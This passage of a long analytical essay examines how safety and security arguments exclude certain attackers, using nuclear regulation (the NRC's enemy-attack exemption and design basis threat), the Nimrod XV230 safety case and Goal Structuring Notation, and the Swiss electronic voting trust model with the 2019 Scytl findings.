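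Other designers are copying the exclusion. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a way to run encrypted AI models on edge devices, which work outside central data centres. It excludes physical attacks that need invasive access to the hardware, such as TEE.fail and Battering RAM. The exclusion has its own heading, so it is easy to find. But the best argument for excluding these attacks was that the hardware sits in a guarded building, and an edge device may not be in one.

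## Nuclear plants: enemy attack as the state's responsibility

Intel expects the people who rely on its chips to find out who guards the building, whereas American nuclear regulators in the 1960s left defense against the attackers they excluded to the state. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, does not require a company that wants to build or run a reactor to add features specifically to protect it from attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". This exemption, set out in NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13), also covers companies that want advance approval for a site or a reactor design.

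### A Miami resident and the Cuban arsenal

Early in 1966 the utility Florida Power & Light applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who acted as his own lawyer, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because he feared a bombing attack from Cuba. In the opinion on his later appeal, *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*, Judge McGowan (1968) quotes Siegel's argument that the AEC should consider the probability of an attack between 1970 and 2011, when the reactors would be running, rather than in 1967.

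The hearing board let Siegel take part, but on 14 February 1967 it asked the AEC whether it should consider enemy attack. The AEC replied within a week that it did not, in practice, require special protection against such attacks, that it had already approved a proposed rule to that effect, and that the board should not consider the subject. When Siegel tried to cross-examine witnesses about it, the board upheld the objections. The AEC had thus excluded enemy attack from his hearing months before it adopted the rule on 19 September.

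Siegel also commented on the proposed rule and asked for a formal hearing with evidence on the record. The AEC refused but invited him to present his views in person to its director of regulation, which he did not do.

The AEC gave three reasons for the exclusion. First, civilian companies could neither accurately predict how an enemy would attack nor design defences against it. Second, defence was by long tradition the military's job, and all citizens shared the burden. Third, much of the relevant information was secret or unsuitable for a public hearing.

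The first reason is convincing for an all-out attack, since nobody expects a utility to build a reactor that withstands every modern weapon. It is a weaker reason to require nothing, because a company could still design for a few named weapons. The third is mainly an objection to public hearings, because a regulator can describe an attacker in a secret document and make owners plan for it, as the NRC has since done. The AEC's best argument was therefore the tradition that armies, not power companies, fight foreign enemies. It relied on this tradition when it adopted the rule, writing that protection against hostile acts was the responsibility of "the nation's defense establishment" and the agencies with internal security functions.

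The appeal court upheld the permits and the rule in August 1968. McGowan found that Congress had given the AEC unusually broad discretion and had not told it to consider enemy action. In his view, Congress expected applicants to prove their plants secure against their "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", not against whatever a foreign enemy might have by 1984. He held that the AEC could exclude enemy attack, but not that it had to, so the NRC could presumably narrow the exclusion by changing its rules.

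Siegel's complaints about procedure failed for the same reason. If the AEC could treat enemy attack as irrelevant, he had no right to question anyone about it. A resident who wants to contest this exclusion today has to challenge the rule itself, because a licensing hearing is too late.

### The attackers an owner must defeat

Owners must still defend their plants against other attackers. The NRC's design basis threat is a general description of the adversaries that a plant's physical protection must defend against "with high assurance". It has been in the regulations since 1979. One version covers radiological sabotage, an attack meant to endanger the public with radiation, and another covers the theft of material that could be used in a weapon.

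The public description of the attackers is in section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Purpose and scope*. They may have military training, work in one or more teams, be willing to kill or be killed, and have help from an insider. They may carry automatic weapons and explosives, arrive by land or water, use a vehicle bomb, or attack the plant's computers. This description is much fuller than the "unauthorized user" in the Windows 2000 security target.

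The current public rules require a plant to have at least ten armed responders, but they do not give the number of attackers those responders must beat or the size of the bomb. Owners and inspectors work from restricted documents, and owners must also keep their security plans from unauthorised readers.

The boundary between sections 73.1 and 50.13 is unclear because the first mostly describes what attackers can do and the second describes who they are. A terrorist group could be an "other person" who is an enemy of the United States. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), NRC's proposal to rewrite the security rules, says the design basis threat focuses on "non-state actors". But guards at a fence cannot tell whether a foreign government sent the people cutting through it, and will presumably fight them either way. In practice, the enemy exclusion matters most when an owner decides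 how strong to build the plant and how many guards to hire.

### Industry comments on the list of weapons

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC strengthened the design basis threat through orders to existing plants in April 2003, without first asking for public comment. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group in California, sued together, arguing that the NRC had unlawfully skipped rulemaking. The case became moot when the NRC agreed to hold a rulemaking.

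In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, called the NRC's process for arriving at the new threat generally logical and well defined. Trained threat assessment staff had recommended changes based on what terrorists had shown they could do. The new threat included a larger attacking force, a longer list of weapons and a bigger vehicle bomb, and the number of attackers was generally in line with the staff's original advice.

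NRC staff changed some of their recommendations about the threat plants must defend against after the nuclear industry objected to including certain weapons. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO did not conclude that industry had dictated the result, but found that the way the NRC collected comments created the appearance that it had. If industry did influence the changes, the threat might reflect what owners thought they could afford to defend against rather than what terrorists could do.

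Danielle Brian, who ran the watchdog group POGO, told Congress that the GAO report detailed "inappropriate influence" by the industry. GAO's findings support a weaker conclusion, because the changes that followed the industry's objections were not necessarily caused by them. The public cannot settle the question because the list of weapons is secret.

GAO recommended that an office other than the threat assessment section collect the industry's comments. The NRC agreed, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. Threat assessment staff now give senior managers an initial assessment, and another branch then evaluates stakeholders' views on it. This separates the question of what attackers can do from the question of which attackers an owner should have to stop. Owners have a financial interest in the answer to the first question, though they are entitled to an opinion on the second.

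### Aircraft

The Congressional Research Service (2006) listed what the proposed rule would add to the public description, including attacks from several entry points, boats, a more flexible insider and a vehicle bomb coordinated with another assault. The commissioners approved the final rule in January 2007. The public record of the vote, NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), shows that one of the five, Commissioner Jaczko, disapproved part of it.

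The rule did not include attack from the air, although Congress had told the NRC to "consider" it. The danger was not new. Deinken reports in *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power* that in November 1972 three hijackers made an airline pilot circle the nuclear complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and threatened to crash into it.

In its published rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the NRC said that active defence against aircraft belongs to other parts of the federal government, including the military. It also relied on measures it had already ordered to limit the damage from a crash. It based this position on a general principle that the design basis threat should include only attackers a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat. Public Citizen called this the "reasonableness" limit and argued that it did not meet the NRC's duty to ensure adequate protection.

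Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the State of New York, with California's support, challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in San Francisco. They also challenged the NRC's partial rejection of an earlier petition from the Committee to Bridge the Gap, which had asked for shields against air attack. Hall (2009), writing for the court in *Public Citizen v. NRC*, rejected the challenge. Courthouse News reported the central point, that "adequate protection" does not mean "absolute protection", so owners need not guard against every possible attack.

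The NRC was right that guards should not be shooting at airliners, but that objection does not apply to shields, which an owner could build without the powers of an air force. The better answer to the petition was that other measures made shields unnecessary, a factual claim that engineers can test. The court did not settle whether that claim was correct, because it asked only whether the NRC had acted lawfully and given adequate reasons.

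### Why this is more than an omission

An obligation can be transferred only if someone else takes it on. In 1967 the AEC named the defence establishment and the internal security agencies, and in 2007 the NRC pointed to the federal bodies that protect the airspace. AMD did not say who would deal with the physical attacks it excluded.

The nuclear exclusion is also a regulation made under a statute, and a court has confirmed that the regulator had the power to make it. Anyone can read it, comment on a proposed change, petition for a new rule or go to court. Siegel and Public Citizen both lost, but they obtained written reasons that critics can still examine decades later, which no user of a payment terminal received.

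But the AEC transferred this responsibility to the armed forces without any recorded agreement from them. The passage of the 1967 notice that McGowan quotes does not mention a military plan, unit or promise. The AEC was describing a duty the armed forces already had to the whole country, which is weaker than a duty to protect a particular reactor.

The AEC also wrote that the risk of enemy attack "is shared by the nation as a whole". The nation does share the cost of defence, but the radiation would fall mainly on people who live near the plant, such as Siegel. The state did not take over the whole financial risk either. A 1957 law provided private insurance and government indemnities for nuclear accidents, but McGowan notes that it specifically excluded claims arising from an act of war. A family harmed by an enemy bomber's attack on a plant therefore had no claim under that scheme, even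 though the owner did not have to design against such an attack.

### Whether the state took up the threat

The state probably does defend nuclear plants against a foreign government's armed forces, in the general sense that the AEC intended. The United States has an air force and a navy, and no enemy has bombed Turkey Point. But this is weak evidence that the state took on responsibility for protecting the plants, because the same would be true if nobody in the military had ever thought about reactors. Neither the 1967 rule nor the 2007 rule gives residents a way to find out whether a fighter could reach their local plant in time.

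For aircraft threats, part of the burden went back to the owners. In March 2009 the NRC required plants to have procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats and strategies for dealing with fires, according to Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). That year it also required new reactors to have design features to keep a large airliner crash from causing a serious release. It rejected a requirement that existing plants add barriers, because it considered the measures already in place sufficient.

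| Attacker | Who stops the attack | What the plant's owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Armed raiders within the design basis threat | The owner's guards | Detect, assess, intercept and defeat them |
| Hijacked airliner | Federal agencies, including the military | Have response procedures and fire strategies; in new reactors, also design for the impact |
| Armed forces of an enemy state | The military | Nothing specific |

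This arrangement for aircraft is more defensible than the one for enemy states because the government keeps the task that only it can perform, while the owner prepares in case the government fails. The AEC had already noted in 1967 that containment buildings and rapid shutdown systems would help in an enemy attack, although that was not their purpose. It could have asked for modest improvements of that kind and still left the fighting to the army.

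### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, including the reactor security rules. On 28 October the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, sent the NRC a letter recommending changes to the design basis threat. *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Simonian, 2026) records that NRC staff met NEI to clarify the recommendations. Simonian worked in a policy branch, which fits the separation that GAO had recommended. *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that later in February the agency abandoned three planned rules on the security of spent fuel and a waste repository, partly because of the order.

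The main proposal followed in June. The NRC would keep the design basis threat as the standard that plants must meet, but change many of the related requirements. "High assurance" would become "reasonable assurance", which the commissioners had declared functionally equivalent in 2016. Owners would decide how many armed responders they need, instead of having to keep at least ten. Each member of a security shift would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year, although each plant would still hold at least one a year. The agency estimates that the changes would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all for the industry.

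Two of the changes affect excluded threats. The first would let an owner rely partly or entirely on the police to fight off attackers, though relying entirely on outside forces would require the NRC's approval first. The attacker would still be within scope, but part of the response would move to outside forces, often a local police department. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), its nuclear safety director, Edwin Lyman, objected that police have competing priorities, may arrive late, and lack the training and resources to stop modern terrorists. A police department is at least easier to consult than the defence establishment, and the NRC could require the department's written agreement as a condition of approval.

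The second change would let an owner work out whether an attacker within the design basis threat could cause a release of radiation above set dose limits. The plant would be exempt from the rest of the main physical protection rule if the attacker could not do so even when guards and operators took no action. Lyman's organisation says the new limits would allow a release greater than that from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, whereas the current rule is meant to prevent serious damage to the reactor core. The NRC replies in effect that existing plants would comply by continuing to prevent such damage.

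The secret part of the design basis threat already determines how strong a plant's defences must be. Under the proposal, it could also determine whether a new reactor needs armed guards at all. Removing one weapon from the list could exempt a plant from needing guards, and the public would see only that the plant had qualified. This would make GAO's concern about who influences the list more serious. The Union of Concerned Scientists also reports that the NRC has eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, where the separation between threat assessment and industry comments was set up. The agency would need to preserve that separation elsewhere.

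The NRC held a public meeting in July and extended the comment period, and the security rule was still a proposal in early September 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new reactors and supports the wider rewrite, is worried about how much outsiders can see. Its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* urges the agency to publish what its staff send to the commissioners and to release the commissioners' voting records. In 2007, a critic of the design basis threat could see which commissioner had dissented.

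## The Nimrod safety case and the diagrams used to draw such arguments

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Helmand province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started accidentally when fuel reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. Eighteen months earlier, the manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had completed a safety case for the Nimrod.

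The Nimrod safety case dealt with accidents rather than attacks, but reviewers can miss an unwritten assumption about accidents in the same way they can miss an unwritten limit on attackers. The Nimrod review is also unusually well documented, because an official investigation looked into what each reviewer had read.

### What the manufacturer told its customer

The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to lead the investigation. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. The danger had built up over twenty years, as the aircraft's makers installed a hot-air duct close to a fuel tank in about 1969, connected more equipment to the duct in about 1979 and added a permanent refuelling system in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the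 loss.

New regulations made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's makers, did the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case and the MOD's project team did the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, which quotes the Nimrod Review, the work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

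The Review's main findings are in its executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints. BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The groups overlapped, since both included hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct. For many of these hazards, BAE had only vaguely recommended further work.

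At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the task was finished and could be signed off. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

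Anyone who read BAE's reports carefully could presumably have counted the open hazards, but the project team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then classified H73, one of the hazards BAE had left open, as "Tolerable". When the Review came out, BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledged "a number of failings" in how the company had applied its own procedures, and apologised for them.

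### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave attributed the carelessness to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork and saw no reason to look hard at an open hazard.

The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were evidence of its safety only under the conditions of those years. The RAF had flown it much more intensively since the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The aircraft were ageing, and the MOD kept postponing their retirement. There had also been warnings, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004. Nobody wrote down the claim that the aircraft's record showed it was safe. If somebody had, a reviewer could have asked whether the record still applied.

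The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, were best placed to question the safety case. They knew how the RAF refuelled and repaired the aircraft, and they bore the risk if it was wrong. According to Haddon-Cave, none of them took part in writing the safety case and very few knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would set out to manage risk instead of assuming safety. He also recommended giving front-line staff a major role in writing them. In his December statement, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name does not seem to have caught on everywhere, since the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the MOD set up after the Review, titled its guidance *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. The manual reports that safety cases are still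 too often a store of evidence without a coherent thread linking it to the claim.

### The parts of a diagram

Haddon-Cave also criticised the charts that consultants drew for military safety cases. He had seen some that were yards long. The charts use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed to show how a claim depends on evidence. A volunteer working group, the ACWG, now maintains the definition in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021).

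An invented example shows how the notation works. Suppose a company that makes a hospital pump for feeding painkiller into a patient's vein wants to argue that nobody can tamper with the dose. It gives 20 volunteers with no technical training an hour each with the pump's keypad, and another hour with its data port and a laptop. None of them manages to change the dose.

| Element | Shape | In the pump argument |
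|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | G1: No attacker on the ward can change the dose. G2: No attacker can change it at the keypad. G3: No attacker can change it through the data port |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each route to the dose setting |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | The results of the two trials |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The pump is on an open ward of a general hospital |
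| Assumption | Oval marked A | Nurses keep their access codes to themselves |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The strategy is suitable because the design has only two routes |

Arrows with solid heads lead from G1 through the strategy to G2 and G3, and from each of those to a circle. Arrows with hollow heads connect the context, assumption and justification to the goal or strategy they concern.

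A reviewer who doubts the evidence could point out that 20 failures out of 20 do not prove much, because at the usual 95 per cent confidence level they are still compatible with one novice in seven succeeding (1 − 0.05^(1/20) is about 0.14). A reviewer who checks the scope would notice that all the volunteers were novices, whereas G1 concerns every attacker. G1 follows from the trials only if attackers are novices, the same limit as in the UK AI Security Institute's example safety case for AI misuse.

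### One limit in four places

The company could write the limit as another goal, "Everyone who attacks a pump on the ward is a novice", next to G2 and G3. Readers expect a goal to have support, so they will look for a circle beneath it, perhaps containing the hospital's incident records. If the company has no records, readers will easily see that the circle is missing. One reliable report of a skilled attacker would refute the goal.

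The company could instead put the same sentence in an oval at the side, as an assumption. Readers can still see it, and it can still be false. But an author does not have to support an assumption, so a critic has no records to examine and must find some herself, and if she finds none, the assumption stands.

If the limit is recorded as context, it becomes a note beside G1: "Attacker: a person with no technical training". A critic cannot refute this definition by finding a skilled attacker, because skilled people no longer count as attackers. She has to argue that the company chose the wrong definition, which is a less clear-cut dispute. CEN's definition of burglar resistance, which leaves out anyone who copies the key, works the same way.

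The note may also contain only a reference, such as "Attacker: see the threat glossary, section 4". The diagram then does not show the limit. A critic has to get the glossary, find the definition and work out how it limits G1 before she can object to it. If the company later changes the definition to "a person with no training in medical devices", the claim covers many more people, but the diagram stays the same.

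Tim Kelly of the University of York, who helped develop GSN, warned in a list of common traps about diagrams with the goal "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated". Such a diagram refers the reader to a separate hazard log for support, but the log may be much messier than the goal suggests. A summary slide can have the same problem, as the Nimrod project team found out.

A diagram cannot hold every definition, so some must go in linked documents. The company's best option is to put the limit in G1 itself, as "No one without technical training can change the dose". This is a weaker claim for a brochure, but a hospital that reads only G1 will know what the claim covers.

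### What context means

Patrick Graydon, a researcher on safety arguments, examined GSN's context element in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument Confidence* (2014). He found that definitions of the element allow several interpretations and conflict with the advice on building well-supported arguments. He warned that if readers do not agree on how a piece of context affects the main claim, their confidence in the system's safety may be misplaced.

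In later, more precise technical work, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), which hosts the GSN working group, translated the notation into the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a common exchange format for software tools. In this translation, an assumption is a claim with the status "assumed", and a justification is a claim with the status "axiomatic", the word CCMB uses for a vendor's definition of its security problem. Context is not a claim. A program that lists every unsupported claim in the pump argument would therefore include the assumption about novices but miss the definition given as context.

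A proposal to OMG, the standards body responsible for that format, would define context as a rule for interpreting a phrase. The rule would apply to the element it is attached to, to everything in the same module of the argument that directly or indirectly supports that element, and to notes attached to any of these. If the company attached its definition of "attacker" to G1, the definition would also apply to G2 and G3. It would not apply to a sub-argument that the software team wrote in a separate module, so "attacker" could mean a novice in one module and anybody in the other.

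Whether a limit is a claim also matters when a reviewer calculates her confidence in an argument. Suppose she is 95 per cent confident in each of G2 and G3 and 60 per cent confident that all attackers are novices, and treats the three as independent. If the limit is a goal, her confidence in G1 is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 54 per cent. If the limit is context, the calculation leaves it out and the result is about 90 per cent, which makes the pump seem much safer without any new evidence about attackers.

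GSN and similar notations typically lack rules for deriving confidence, as Herd (2026) points out in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. Several researchers have proposed such rules. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed these proposals for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and showed that they can give implausible results.

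### Two reviewers, 45 fallacies

Reviewers disagree a good deal about what is wrong with an argument. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examines three published safety arguments, chosen from eight because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. The first supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The second argued that a clay formation in Switzerland could hold radioactive waste safely for ten million years. The third was a preliminary study for a single European air traffic system. Two of the co-authors independently read all three, marked any reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

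| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Final list | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | Nine pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Clay repository | 22 pages of prose | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Single air traffic system | Two pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies on the final lists were found by both reviewers. This is partly because the vertical separation case used one weak inference 15 times, and reviewer B marked it every time while reviewer A marked it only at first. If that inference is counted as a single fallacy, the overlap is still only 5 out of 31.

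The most relevant category is "omission of key evidence", in which an otherwise complete argument lacks something it needs. The final lists contain five omissions, each noticed by only one of the two reviewers. Five is few, and Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to collect more fallacies, not to measure agreement. Both reviewers were looking for any kind of faulty reasoning, so the study doesn't show how often a reviewer asked to find missing assumptions would succeed. Still, the result suggests that a single reviewer is likely to miss gaps.

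The clay case also assumed that future human intruders would have only present-day technology "or moderate developments thereof". Greenwell and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to avoid over ten million years, but note that unforeseen inventions could defeat the analysis. A panel of experts chose which other uncertainties to study. Greenwell and colleagues recommend that the argument mention some of the scenarios that experts suggested and the panel rejected, with the reasons. For an argument about attackers, this would mean listing some of the attackers whom the team discussed and dropped.

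Greenwell and colleagues turned their findings into a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to check, in eight categories. They left out deliberate deception, on the assumption that safety arguments do not contain it, and wishful thinking, because authors are very unlikely to write it down. These omissions are understandable in a checklist of written reasoning, but a reviewer applying it to the Nimrod safety case would have found no entry for what BAE concealed at the handover, and probably none for a belief nobody had written down.

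*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, starts from the premise that people still review safety arguments by hand, which takes a lot of work and costly expertise, and that software might help detect fallacies. Software can find an unsupported goal more easily than a definition that leaves out people it should include.

### Recording the doubts

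The basic form of Claims-Arguments-Evidence, an alternative to GSN, has only the three elements in its name. For the pump argument, the writer would briefly explain why the trials support G1. Because there is no separate shape for context, the limit on attackers belongs in a claim or in that explanation, where a reader is more likely to see it. The writer could still put it in a definition elsewhere, so the format reduces the problem without removing it.

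Assurance 2.0 is a stricter method that builds on Claims-Arguments-Evidence. Its developers designed it mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls and nuclear plants. It requires three kinds of judgement. The first is a yes-or-no judgement of whether the evidence and reasoning make a sound argument, like a check on a logical proof. The second is negative and concerns defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim may be false. The third is whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

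The soundness check would catch the pump company if it left out the limit, because G1 does not follow from trials on novices without it, but not if the company defined "attacker" as a novice, since the argument would then be logically valid. A reviewer could address this by recording defeaters such as "The definition of 'attacker' leaves out people who are likely to attack the pump" and "A skilled person could publish instructions that a novice can follow". The company would have to answer each defeater with evidence, change the claim, or openly accept the defeater as a remaining doubt. The record also keeps the answered doubts, so later readers can see which attackers somebody thought about.

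A defeater can be recorded only if somebody thinks of it, and authors may choose weak ones that they can easily answer. A recorded doubt may also have no effect, as happened with Nimrod, where H73 was listed as an open hazard. A list of doubts helps only if the person who approves the system has to read it and respond.

GSN has moved in a similar direction. ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists "dialectic", which lets people draw a challenge to part of an argument in the diagram itself, and confidence arguments, which explain separately why a reader should trust a particular link, such as the arrow between a goal and its context. The pump company could use a confidence argument to explain why it is reasonable to define attackers as novices, and critics could then dispute that reasoning. These arguments would be even more useful if the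 notation required one whenever a context narrows a claim.

The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, does not prescribe a notation. CSA Group, which publishes the Canadian edition, describes the standard's essential concept as stating claims and supporting them through argument and evidence. Part 2 lists what an assurance case must contain, including explicit assumptions, but does not set criteria for the quality of these parts. The oval with "Attackers are novices" would therefore meet the requirement to state assumptions.

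### Whether the notation is to blame

Defenders of safety cases and GSN reply that the fault lies in how people use them. Haddon-Cave himself defends safety cases this way. He told the nuclear engineers that safety cases are invaluable if people use them properly, and his dozen complaints about military ones concern matters such as length, outsourcing and audits that check only the process. Kelly's traps are also mostly mistakes by authors and readers. For example, he warned that complex, coloured diagrams dazzle people, and that nobody can judge an argument by the number of boxes.

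This reply is convincing for the Nimrod. Two organisations approved reports that they had read carelessly or not at all, and a different format would not have made them read properly. Haddon-Cave did worry that GSN itself can become too complex, and that because it starts from the conclusion that a system is safe, the author may work backwards to justify it. The second worry applies to any safety case that begins with its conclusion, including one in prose.

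Greenwell and colleagues found 43 of the 45 fallacies in the two GSN arguments and only 2 in the 22 pages of prose. The difference may not be due to the diagrams, because a comparison of three safety cases on different subjects cannot separate the effect of the format from the quality of the work. The diagrams may even have helped reveal the fallacies, because a box that does not support the box above it is easier to spot than a weak paragraph.

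The reply is less convincing about limits on attackers. A careful author can put such a limit in the claim, but the rules of the notation also allow an equally careful author to put it in a context element, where nobody has to support it. The author may even think this is tidier. This is a fairly small weakness in the notation, and a working group could fix it.

Kelly also made a point that applies to any notation, that a safety case takes one skill to build the argument and another to challenge its assumptions. He thought the second was too often missing. QinetiQ was supposed to supply it on the Nimrod. According to *The Nimrod Review*, the company sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and asked no intelligent questions there.

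## Swiss electronic voting: an attacker model written into law and open to challenge

For its internet voting system, the Swiss government hires outsiders to ask the kind of questions that QinetiQ did not, and lets anyone else ask them too. They all start from numbered lists of the parts that the system's designers may trust, which are in the annex to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Verordnung der BK über die elektronische Stimmabgabe* (2022), the Ordinance on Electronic Voting. The Chancellery authorises each online ballot, and the cantons, Switzerland's member states, run it.

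### How voters and auditors check a result

Suppose voters are deciding whether to build a tunnel. The canton posts each voter a letter with secret credentials and a code for each answer, say 417 for yes and 902 for no. The voter enters "yes" on her laptop, which shows her the code the voting system sends back. If it is 417, her vote arrived as she entered it. A virus that changed her answer to "no" would receive 902, and it could not show 417 instead because it has no access to the letter. If the code is wrong, she can stop and vote by post or in person. Otherwise, she confirms her vote with another secret from the letter and checks a final code.

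The Chancellery requires that an attacker have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of faking this check, so a numeric code needs at least three digits. After the vote, auditors use their own equipment to check a mathematical proof that the count includes every registered vote, unaltered. An attacker who shifts the result by 0.1 per cent must have at most a 1 per cent chance of forging that proof.

Four control components operate behind the server, separate machines that each record the votes and help produce the codes and proofs. A set-up component run by the canton generates the secrets before the ballot.

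### Trusted for one purpose, hostile for another

The Chancellery gives a separate list for each property that the system must have.

| Part | Voter's check of her own vote | Auditors' check of the count | Secrecy of the vote | Stopping votes in another person's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter's computer or phone | Hostile | Hostile | Trusted | Hostile |
| Server, and any part not in this table | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile |
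| Control components | One of four trusted | One of four trusted | One of four trusted, but none if a private company runs them all | One of four trusted |
| Set-up component | Trusted | Hostile | Trusted | Trusted |
| Printing office | Trusted | Hostile | Trusted | Trusted |
| Auditors and their equipment | Hostile | One auditor and one device trusted | Hostile | Hostile |

Designers must also assume that a significant share of voters is hostile. Designers are not allowed to choose which control component is the honest one, so the system has to work whichever it is.

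"Hostile" means that the attacker already controls the part and knows all its secrets. For the cantons' risk assessments, the annex describes three kinds of attacker, namely an outsider with average resources, an insider, and a hostile organisation that may have state backing. These categories do not affect the design of the cryptography. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's explanatory report, *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022), states that it is irrelevant whether the attacker gained control by threats, hacking or deception. The only implicit limit on skill is that the attacker cannot break the encryption or its implementation in the code. This avoids the arguments about expertise and budgets that come with attack potential and attacker tiers, and moves the argument to whether anyone could take over a trusted part.

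The Chancellery admits that "trustworthy" is a surprising word for these parts, because they most need protection. The word means that the cryptographers can leave protecting them to somebody else, and the next chapter of the annex sets out how this is done. The canton must run the set-up component and at least one control component itself. Two people must watch the set-up and printing machines while the machines process critical data, and only visible cables may connect the machines. Somebody else, mostly the canton, must therefore guard against each threat that the cryptography excludes.

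Voters are partly responsible for keeping their votes secret. The cryptography does not stop a virus on a voter's laptop from reading her vote as she enters it, which the Chancellery calls a "conscious decision" made for the sake of user-friendliness. The voter must at least be able to check that the server has sent her computer the correct software.

The annex also describes one attack that designers do not have to prevent. An attacker who controls the server could block every vote except those of three neighbours. If all three voted no, the published result would reveal how each of them voted. The Chancellery recommends that, before counting, cantons consider whether a suspiciously small number of votes points to an attack. Vote-buying is not on the cryptographers' list either, and cantons deal with it in their risk assessments.

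### The findings of 2019

The main assumptions are older than the present ordinance. In its November 2018 slides, *Trust in E-Voting*, the Swiss Federal Chancellery explained that voters or observers could detect fraud if one of four trustees behaved correctly and the printing office did not leak the codes. It listed a proof, an audit, certification and publication of the source code among the safeguards for this claim.

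Swiss Post was then offering the cantons a system built by the election software company Scytl. Three independent researchers, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, examined the code. Lewis (2019) recalls that they refused to sign any non-disclosure agreement and contacted Swiss Post only as a courtesy.

The first flaw that Lewis, Pereira and Teague reported in *Ceci n’est pas une preuve* was in the mixing of votes. Several servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody can match them to voters, and each server proves that it changed no votes. The proof relies on commitments, in which a server fixes a number in advance and reveals it later, as if from a sealed envelope. In Scytl's software, a server generated the random values behind its own commitments. If it kept those values, it had a trapdoor and could open a commitment to any number. It could then substitute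 some of the votes and still produce a proof that passed verification.

The second finding was that a server could forge the proof that it had decrypted the votes correctly. Lewis, Pereira and Teague reported in *How not to prove your election outcome* that a cheating server could turn valid votes into nonsense that nobody would count. In a longer paper with the same title, Haines, Lewis and colleagues reported failures in both the voter's check and the auditors' check as the ordinance defined them.

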